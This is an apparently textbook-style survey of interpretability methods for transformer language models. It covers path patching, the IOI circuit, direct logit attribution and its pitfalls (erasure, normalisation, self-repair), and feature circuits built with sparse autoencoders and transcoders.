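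Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should end in "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John", but it also changes the answer's position in the first sentence. If the first sentence is also changed to begin "Mary and John", the answer is still "John" but its position is the same as in the original prompt, so patching components that track only the position should have no effect. Activation patching remains in wide use, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the choice of counterfactual prompt in effect defines the task under study.

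### Path patching with two heads

Patching a head's output also changes what later heads receive, so the result combines the head's direct effect with their responses. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these. They choose a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. The method has four steps:

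1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, but recompute the MLPs and normalisation.
3. Record what the receiver would get in this run. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the logits already give the result.
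4. Otherwise, run the original prompt once more and replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Recompute everything after it, including other heads, and compare the logits with those of the unaltered run.

For example, a model might have an early head A, a later head B and a final MLP, with a residual stream that is a single number. The stream starts at 1 on the original prompt and at 0 on the new one. Head A adds twice the stream's value, then head B adds half the updated value. If the stream then exceeds 4, the MLP adds the excess. The final value of the stream is the logit difference.

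| | Original prompt | A patched, all else recomputed | Path from A to logits | Path from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of stream | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head A | 2 | 0 (new prompt) | 0 (new prompt) | 2 |
| Head B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 (frozen) | 0.5 (from recorded input) |
| MLP | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Drop from original | – | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues would report a direct effect of 2.5 for head A. Of this, 2 comes directly through the residual stream and 0.5 comes from the MLP's response to the change, which their definition counts as part of the direct effect. The effects along the two paths sum to 4, but patching A everywhere lowers the logit difference by only 3.5. The sum is larger because the change along either path is enough to turn off the MLP, so its 0.5 is counted twice.

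### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference was 3.56. The new prompts, which supplied the patched activations, used three unrelated names in the same sentence, so that no name was repeated.

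They started at the logits and worked backwards, using the heads found at each step as the receivers for the next. The table labels heads by layer and head number, both counted from zero.

| Receiver | Heads found | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers: attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Final residual stream | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers: lower the logit of the name they attend to |
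| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads: turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token heads: attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads: attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | Less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads |
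| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads: copy information about "John" to the next token |

Wang and colleagues relied on reasoning when they chose to study the name movers' queries. The values seemed only to copy names, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its keys probably contain little about the task, so they did not investigate the values or keys further. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched the queries, keys and values, and found that the values mattered most and the queries had no significant effect. For the induction heads, they looked for effects through the keys because the known induction mechanism relies on them. They also tested the queries and found no significant effect.

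The previous token heads, which are in early layers, influence the output indirectly through three later groups of heads. Their outputs enter the keys of the induction heads, whose outputs enter the values of the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads' outputs then enter the queries of the name movers. The previous token heads therefore affect the logits by changing where the name movers attend, but they don't supply the name that the name movers copy.

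To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues patched in those heads' outputs from prompts that changed either the repeated name or its position in the first part of the sentence. Position had the larger effect. Reversing the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name received the higher logit. Replacing the repeated name with a random one lowered it only to 2.45. The two effects were nearly additive, and their sum predicted the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference.

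When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by just 5% because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. This is an example of self-repair. They added eight of these backups to the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) that patching heads one at a time gives misleading scores in such cases, and can even rank the backups above the name movers.

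When Wang and colleagues replaced all heads outside the circuit with their average outputs, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. But removing some sets of heads from the circuit had a very different effect from removing the same heads from the whole model. The largest mismatch was 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit does not fully describe how the model does the task.

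If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, as the account holds, mentioning "Mary" again should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead.

The MLPs remain largely unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. Some connections labelled direct may therefore depend on substantial processing by MLPs.

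Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found nearly the same circuit in GPT-2 medium. One difference was that the larger model's negative name mover attended to the repeated name and lowered its logit, which helped the model. They also studied a task in which the model must name an object's colour, and 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same as for IOI. The circuit therefore seems to include a mechanism for choosing among candidates in the text, whether or not they are names.

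### Testing a set of paths

Wang and colleagues looked for paths where a change lowered the logit difference. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead listed all the paths thought to matter, fed a different input to every other path, and checked whether the output stayed the same.

To do this, they give each path its own copy of the input. A network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

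With a separate input for each of its four paths, this becomes

G(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = f₁(f₀(x₄) + x₃) + f₀(x₂) + x₁.

To test the claim that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, one replaces x₄ with another input and leaves the other three unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that this measures Pearl's path-specific effect. They score a hypothesis by how much error it avoids:

Proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change if no tested path matters)

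They applied this to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, using ordinary web text. The measure was the change in loss on each token, and the baseline replaced the input to every path through the two heads. The initial hypothesis was the simple account of induction, with queries and values taken directly from token embeddings and keys from a previous token head. They then added paths in stages:

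| Paths included | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Simple account of induction | 28.2% |
| Also first-layer heads that process the same token | 48.6% |
| Also matches with up to three earlier tokens | 55.2% |
| Also keys that mark words likely to be repeated | 73.5% |

When the inputs were tested separately, including first-layer processing of the same token raised the score for values from 64.1% to 86.2% and for queries from 48.7% to 72.6%, but the score for keys hardly changed, from about 53% to 55.8%. This suggested that the keys also used information from further back, so the longer matches were added to the hypothesis. The last addition came from examining the tokens on which the hypothesis still failed, which showed that one of the heads also tended to copy words, such as names, that had already appeared, even without a matching sequence before them.

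These results do not contradict the clean behaviour that Elhage and colleagues saw on repeated random tokens. Real text contains more reasons to attend to an earlier word, and the same head can use several of them. The test is also strict, because it counts the change on every token. Wang and colleagues instead compared average logit differences, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

A high score shows that the listed paths are enough to reproduce the output, but not that they are the only ones the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a majority vote among identical components. A hypothesis that includes just over half of them would score 100%, even though the network also uses the others.

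### Chosen prompts and whole heads

Both kinds of path patching depend on a second prompt, so they cannot measure the effect of information that is the same in both prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small completed with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing the input with one from a prompt containing a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number. Path patching left that information intact because both prompts contained a number.

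In these studies, path patching also replaced a head's whole output along a path. If the output contains several features, the result is their combined effect, and opposite effects can cancel out. Heimersheim and Nanda note that one can patch smaller units, including the features of a sparse autoencoder, but this requires finding the features first. Wang and colleagues partly separated these effects by varying names and positions independently. They found that the S-inhibition heads pass on information about the first "John" and its position, but not which directions in the heads' outputs represent it.

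## What happens to an early write before the output reads it

Patching requires a new run of the model for every component or path under test. Direct logit attribution (DLA) needs only one ordinary run. It takes the vector c that a component wrote into the residual stream at the final position and computes

DLA(c) = (c · u) / σ.

This is the direct-path formula for a feature, applied to everything a head, an MLP or a neuron wrote. As before, u is the unembedding vector of a chosen token and σ is the normalisation factor from that run. To compare two tokens, one replaces u with the difference between their unembedding vectors.

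The direct-effect calculation skips all the layers between the write and the output. An early write passes many blocks that can cancel it or respond to it, while a write in the last layer passes almost none. In Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect on the top token's logit, although replacing their outputs had a large total effect. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how much of a write's direction remains at the output of a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths.

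### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole stream h after some layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Because h is the sum of all writes so far, the logit lens gives a running total of their direct contributions, except that it usually recomputes the normalisation factor at each layer. The logit lens assumes that the model already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a more general method, the J-lens, in which a matrix J stands in for all later layers. Setting J to the identity gives the logit lens, which treats the later layers as if they did nothing.

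This assumption fails most in early layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a 12-layer model, the logit lens ranked the right next token first 3.0% of the time after the first layer, 10.8% after the seventh and 39.0% after the last. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output, reached 9.0% after the first layer and 19.0% after the seventh. Early layers therefore contain information about the answer that the unembedding cannot yet decode. But the tuned lens can overstate how much of the computation is complete at a given layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* recounts the objection that its training is correlational, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps of a problem and show the final answer.

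The logit lens can also produce nearly arbitrary words at early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), most of the lens's top predictions at early layers were tokens outside the thousand most frequent, probably because most of the vocabulary is outside that thousand.

### Erasure

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components delete earlier writes to free space in the residual stream. They had seen neurons whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, and heads that seemed to write back the negative of what they read. Space is scarce because, by the middle of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

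Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions. They measured how much of a write b remained in a later stream a with the projection ratio,

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²,

which is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. They followed the output of head 0.2, numbering layers and heads from zero. The ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1 and fell to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the output.

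The six heads might have been responding to the same tokens as head 0.2 without reading its output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues removed head 0.2's output from the six heads' value inputs but left it in the stream. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so the erasure depended mostly on the six heads reading head 0.2's output.

Erasure can make DLA overstate how much a logit depends on an early write. Suppose an early write contributes 3.0 to a logit, the heads that read and erase it contribute −2.7, and everything else contributes 1.2. The logit is 1.5, and the early write looks like its main source. But if someone deletes that write, the erasing heads have nothing to cancel, so their contribution disappears too and the logit falls only to 1.2. The write has a direct effect of 3.0, an indirect effect of −2.7 and a total effect of 0.3.

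The cancellation in GELU-4L was less complete when measured in logits. Across the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 text samples, the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues also built prompts to make DLA misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Head 0.2 had a substantial DLA score for preferring "bottom" to "top", but the score barely changed when the head received unrelated text as input, so the head was not using the prompt to choose between the two words. The same replacement strongly changed the scores of other heads that DLA ranked highly. The researchers chose words that already matched the head's output, so these prompts show that such errors can happen but not how common they are.

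*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for cancellation in seven families of larger models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the writes of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. If two such writes have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Writes from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern.

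When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's write up or down, the next layer's opposing write grew or shrank almost in proportion. The cancellation also varied by direction. They approximated the next layer by a linear map and examined the fifty directions in which the earlier write was strongest, which together accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. The map multiplied many of these directions by a factor near −1, so adding the next layer's write to the stream removed them completely. It multiplied others by a factor near 0.5, which strengthened them. A feature found in the stream after one layer may therefore be largely gone after the next. However, these results concern whole vectors and do not measure how much of any logit contribution disappears.

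### Normalisation

DLA uses the normalisation factor from the unaltered run, but removing a write changes that factor and so rescales every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect for the case where all later components keep their outputs. If the factor is S before the removal and S′ after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

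where ΔDE is the change in the component's direct contribution, measured with the old factor. Suppose the logit is 10 and the component contributed 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the loss. If S/S′ is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, although the component had supported the token.

Removing a helpful head tends to shrink the stream, because the head's output often points the same way as other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The factor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

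Freezing the scale (keeping σ at its original value during the intervention) makes DLA equal to the direct effect. To find out how much difference this makes, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the nonlinear step from GPT-2's LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation block at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went.

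This worked for all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On web text similar to the training data, the largest model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. It was less reliable on unusual text. Its average loss on one broader dataset was 130, because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences.

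Baroni and colleagues compared DLA with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. Across the heads of the original GPT-2 small, DLA's average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. It was 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

The zero follows from algebra, because the two quantities have the same formula once the divisor is fixed. The 49% is more informative, but it may overstate the problem for comparisons between tokens. It is based only on the correct token's logit, so it can include shifts that change all logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. Oskin therefore recommends measuring the gap between the logits of the target token and the highest-scoring other token.

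Freezing the scale also omits the effects of components that work by changing it. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. When Baroni and colleagues separately replaced the activations of each of three such neurons with their average, the original model's loss rose, but the loss of the model without LayerNorm did not change. These neurons therefore act through the normalisation factor. DLA on the difference between two logits would attribute almost no effect to them.

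### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers of Chinchilla 7B, ablation, which replaces a component's output, did less damage than DLA predicts. They had expected it to do at least as much, since later layers also lose information they may need. To study this, they used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output with outputs from other prompts and recomputed the direct contribution of every later layer.

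*The Hydra Effect* reports that after an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, a response it calls the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cannot explain this because the model was trained without it.

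An ablation alone cannot distinguish self-repair from erasure. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component whose output x normally equals the input u, and a final output y = x + f. In one version, f is always −x, so y is always 0. In the other, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u when an ablation sets x to 0, so y is u either way. Removing x therefore has zero total effect in both versions. But x never had any net influence on the output in the first version (erasure), whereas it supplied the entire output before the ablation in the second (self-repair).

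Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the total and direct effects:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct contribution

If a head contributed 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They attribute about 30% of it to normalisation, but treat that figure as a rough indication. Part of the rest came from small groups of neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution and stopped when it disappeared. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

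In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 XL on the same kind of "Mary and John" prompts as Wang and colleagues. When they removed ten name-copying heads, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the copied name accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. After a direct loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. One reason is that, before any damage, suppression heads subtracted 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to remove.

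Even so, the large model's backup heads had a larger effect on the output than their direct contributions alone. In a test with a direct loss of 0.85 logits, the remaining heads outside the suppression group gained only 0.07 in total. But when Gupta and colleagues held the main responders at their original outputs, the damage increased by about 0.30, because this also changed what later components did.

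Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair involves no special reaction to damage. In each of four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal from 1 (unaltered) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal from the opposite statement), and the contributions of later units changed roughly linearly with λ.

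For example, a unit might contribute 0.2 − 0.5λ to the verdict. Its contribution is −0.3 in the unaltered model (λ = 1) and 0.2 once the signal is removed (λ = 0). An ablation would make the unit appear to compensate for the lost signal, although the same formula describes its contribution in both cases. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in the example. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other units or tasks.

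They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the interventions differ. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, while moving a neuron towards its value on a matched statement may not.

### An exact sum

DLA's contributions from the embeddings, heads, MLPs and biases still add up exactly to the logit when they are computed with the normalisation factor from the actual run. In the erasure example, 3.0, −2.7 and 1.2 are all correct contributions, but it would be wrong to treat 3.0 as the amount the logit would lose without the early write. Gupta and colleagues relied on the same additivity when they computed direct contributions in both the intact and the damaged model, using the intact model's factor for both. In GPT-2 XL, the differences between these contributions, plus a separate term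 for the change in normalisation, matched the effect of ablation to within 0.004 logits.

DLA can also be a good guide to which components matter. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that DLA and ablation agreed strongly about the effects of individual heads on its prompts. In Oskin's 12-layer model, removing the highest-scoring components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of what DLA implied. But removing the top 128 changed nearly all predictions, while removing 128 random components changed at most 5% of them.

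Such a ranking is less useful for early writes, which can have a large effect with almost no direct score, or a large score that later heads mostly cancel. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking DLA with activation patching and with prompts that have different right answers. Across such prompts, a head that always favours "bottom" will score positively on some and negatively on others, so its average will be close to zero.

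## Effects between sparse features through the residual stream and OV circuits, 2024

Most of the methods described so far treat the output of a head or layer as one unit. In 2024, several groups began to trace effects between single features instead, which greatly increases the number of units. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 234 heads and MLPs, but 425,984 features if one SAE is used for the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. Far fewer matter on any one prompt. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two versions of a prompt, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features changed their activation, and the rest could not explain a difference in the output.

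### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where f lists the feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each feature has a row of W_enc, its read direction e, and a column of W_dec, its write direction d. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the activations. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The difference x − x̂ is the SAE's error.

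A transcoder has the same two equations, but x is the input to an MLP and the target is the MLP's output, so ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² replaces the first term of the loss. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used transcoders to trace effects through MLPs.

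SAEs make it difficult to determine how an early feature affects a later one across prompts. If there is one SAE before an MLP and another after it, the early feature affects the later one through the MLP's neurons, often a very large number of them. Each neuron responds nonlinearly, so the effect depends on everything else in the residual stream. An analyst can multiply the early feature's activation by the local gradient, the rate at which the later feature changes with the early one, but that gradient holds only for the current prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. The gradient does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would fail to do so on other prompts.

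A transcoder's features are its hidden units. An earlier feature affects one of them through one dot product followed by one ReLU, and the analyst can see whether that ReLU is on.

This is useful only if transcoder features are as good as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions as well as or better than SAEs with the same number of active features.

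In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether transcoders and SAEs find the right write directions. They trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time, so the true directions are known. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest learned one was 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for an SAE. The transcoder's directions were still far from exact, even though its size and sparsity matched the real MLP's.

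### The formulas for the two routes

Suppose an early feature has activation a and write direction d, and a later transcoder feature has read direction e and bias b. Leaving out normalisation, the later feature's activation is ReLU(e·x + b), where x is the sum of everything written to the stream so far at that position. One term in the sum is a·d, so the early feature contributes

a (e · d)

through the residual stream.

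If a head at position i attends to the early feature's position j with weight A(i, j), the feature's share of the head's output is A(i, j) · W_OV (a·d). Its contribution to a later feature at position i is therefore

a · A(i, j) · (e · W_OV d).

Replacing e with a token's unembedding vector u turns both formulas into effects on a logit.

With a = 4 and e·d = 0.3, the early feature contributes 1.2 to the input of the later feature's ReLU at its own position. If a head at a later position attends to that position with weight 0.5 and e·W_OV d is 0.2, the early feature contributes 0.4 to the ReLU input at the later position. If all other terms at the early feature's own position, including the bias, sum to −0.4, the later feature's activation there is 0.8. Removing the early feature then lowers this activation to zero, a drop of 0.8 rather than the full 1.2.

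By the same reasoning, the effect through an intermediate feature with read direction e′ and write direction d′ is a (e′·d)(e·d′), as long as that feature is active. Dunefsky and colleagues trace circuits by finding one feature's largest contributors, then repeating the search for each of them while keeping only the strongest paths. They correct for normalisation with a scaling constant, estimated from the size of the activations before and after normalisation. They freeze attention, so their circuits leave out the QK route.

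### What depends on the weights and what depends on the prompt

Each formula has one factor that comes from the trained weights alone and is therefore the same on every prompt.

| Effect of the early feature | From the weights | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| On a later feature at the same position | e · d | a |
| On a later feature, through a head | e · W_OV d | a and A(i, j) |
| On a logit, by the direct path | u · d | a |
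| On a logit, through a head | u · W_OV d | a and A(i, j) |

Researchers can use the weight factors to learn what a feature does without running the model. For instance, Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a feature's read direction with every token embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

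Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) applied the formula for a logit and a head to an 18-layer model. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a gradient calculation identified a basketball feature at "Jordan" in layer 9. The researchers found many heads whose OV circuit turned this feature into a higher logit for "basketball" than for "golf", and the five strongest were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads produced baseball words from a baseball feature and tennis words from a tennis feature, so they seem to extract sports in general.

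One can also calculate e·W_OV d for every pair of features on either side of a layer. With 16,384 features on each side, this gives about 268 million numbers per head. For one head in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, some of the largest are easy to interpret. A feature for scientific research promotes one for past participles and completed actions (0.29), which are common in scientific writing. A feature for mathematical constants promotes one for mathematical expressions (0.36) and suppresses one for social equity (−0.35), perhaps to separate two meanings of "equal". But the largest number, 0.63, is between a feature for the word "little" and one for mathematical equations, for no obvious reason.

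Some of these links may be interference of the kind that Turner, Wu and Batson found between "IN" and "utions". The table also leaves out the MLP between the head and the second set of features, and it doesn't show where the head attends. A large entry therefore matters only if the early feature occurs in real text and the head attends to it.

Ge and colleagues make a stronger claim for such links. If a feature's main contributor is active on a new prompt, they expect the feature to be active too, unless new features suppress it. The contributor must also be strong enough to get past the ReLU's threshold and, if it acts through a head, receive enough attention.

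### Feature circuits in GPT-2 small

To test how much these formulas can reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any of the text that activates them. For a feature in the ninth layer, they took a prompt on which it was strongly active and traced its contributors. At the token where the feature was active, the main contributors were features for semicolons. Attention heads added contributions from a year one token earlier, a surname two tokens earlier and an opening bracket six tokens earlier. The researchers guessed that the feature marks semicolons in academic citations, and the text did contain such a citation, "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

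They also studied prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 37. Earlier work had traced this ability largely to MLP 10 (counting from zero). The transcoder features in that layer responded to ranges of years and raised the logits of later years. Judged by weights alone, their strongest links through attention head 9.1 came from early-layer features for two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

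Transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than neurons did when fewer than 24 units were left active in MLP 10. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, possibly because it raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not recover all of the original model's performance.

Ge and colleagues combined transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs. With attention fixed, every connection between active features is linear, and a feature's score for a target is its activation times the target's gradient with respect to that activation. To find a circuit, they discard a feature during the backward pass as soon as its score falls below a threshold, so effects that pass through it don't count toward the scores of earlier features. On 20 IOI prompts, this preserved more of the logit for a given circuit size than the usual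 method of calculating all the scores and then discarding the low ones.

The first feature studied is active inside square brackets. On text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1% of the first feature's activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". On average, 83.8% of this contribution came through a single head in layer 1. Shares can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. At "3", for example, one bracket has already closed, and a closing-bracket feature lowers the activation through the same head.

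The induction example contains "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a feature that promotes single capital letters helps the model predict "M". One early feature for "M", at the first "M", supplied 35.0% of the capital-letter feature's activation through OV circuits, and seven other features at the same position supplied another 33.0%. Features for "Web" instead helped the induction head attend to the first "M".

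For IOI, Ge and colleagues found much the same types of head as Wang and colleagues, but the features depended on the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the name mover heads found "Mary" through a feature for a name that follows "and". With the first two names swapped, they relied on a feature for a person or object likely to be the main topic. Patching whole heads can easily miss this difference because the same heads are involved in both cases. The evidence comes from only one prompt of each kind, so other names or sentences might involve different features.

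These percentages describe the linear graph, which only approximates GPT-2. The transcoders explained between 73% and 94% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, and Ge and colleagues remove the unexplained part before searching for a circuit. They measure a circuit's contribution without ablating anything. This avoids self-repair, but it cannot show how GPT-2's output would change if a feature were removed.

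### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) kept the original MLPs and used gradients. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They included each SAE's error, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, as a node in the circuit alongside the features, so the model's computation remained complete.

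Each feature's score is its "indirect effect", the change in the output when the feature takes its value from another prompt. The effect is called indirect because the feature is treated as a mediator between the prompt and the output. For the feature itself, this is a total effect, because it includes both the direct path to the unembedding and all paths through later heads and MLPs.

Running the model once per feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate all the effects from gradients:

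estimated effect = (gradient of the output at the clean value) × (patched value − clean value)

This estimate, known as attribution patching, was accurate for most features but too small for features in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Saturation can cause this. Suppose a feature adds its activation to the output, up to a maximum of 1. If its activation falls from 3 to 0, the output falls by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten values between the patched and clean activations, a form of integrated gradients. In the example, the gradient is 1 at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and zero at the other six values, so the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2.

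They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb such as "does". To measure faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and calculated the share of the model's performance that remained. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. This comparison favours features somewhat, because one error node can contain a lot of information. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance.

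A practical test gave clearer evidence that the features were useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They found 67 features that influenced its decisions, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and removed them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing 55 neurons chosen using labels from the balanced set raised accuracy for profession only to 75.5%.

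### Neurons as an alternative

The advantage of sparse features over neurons in these circuits depended partly on the definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including coordinates of the vector an MLP writes to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used the MLP's hidden units, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. This made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B on the same agreement tasks.

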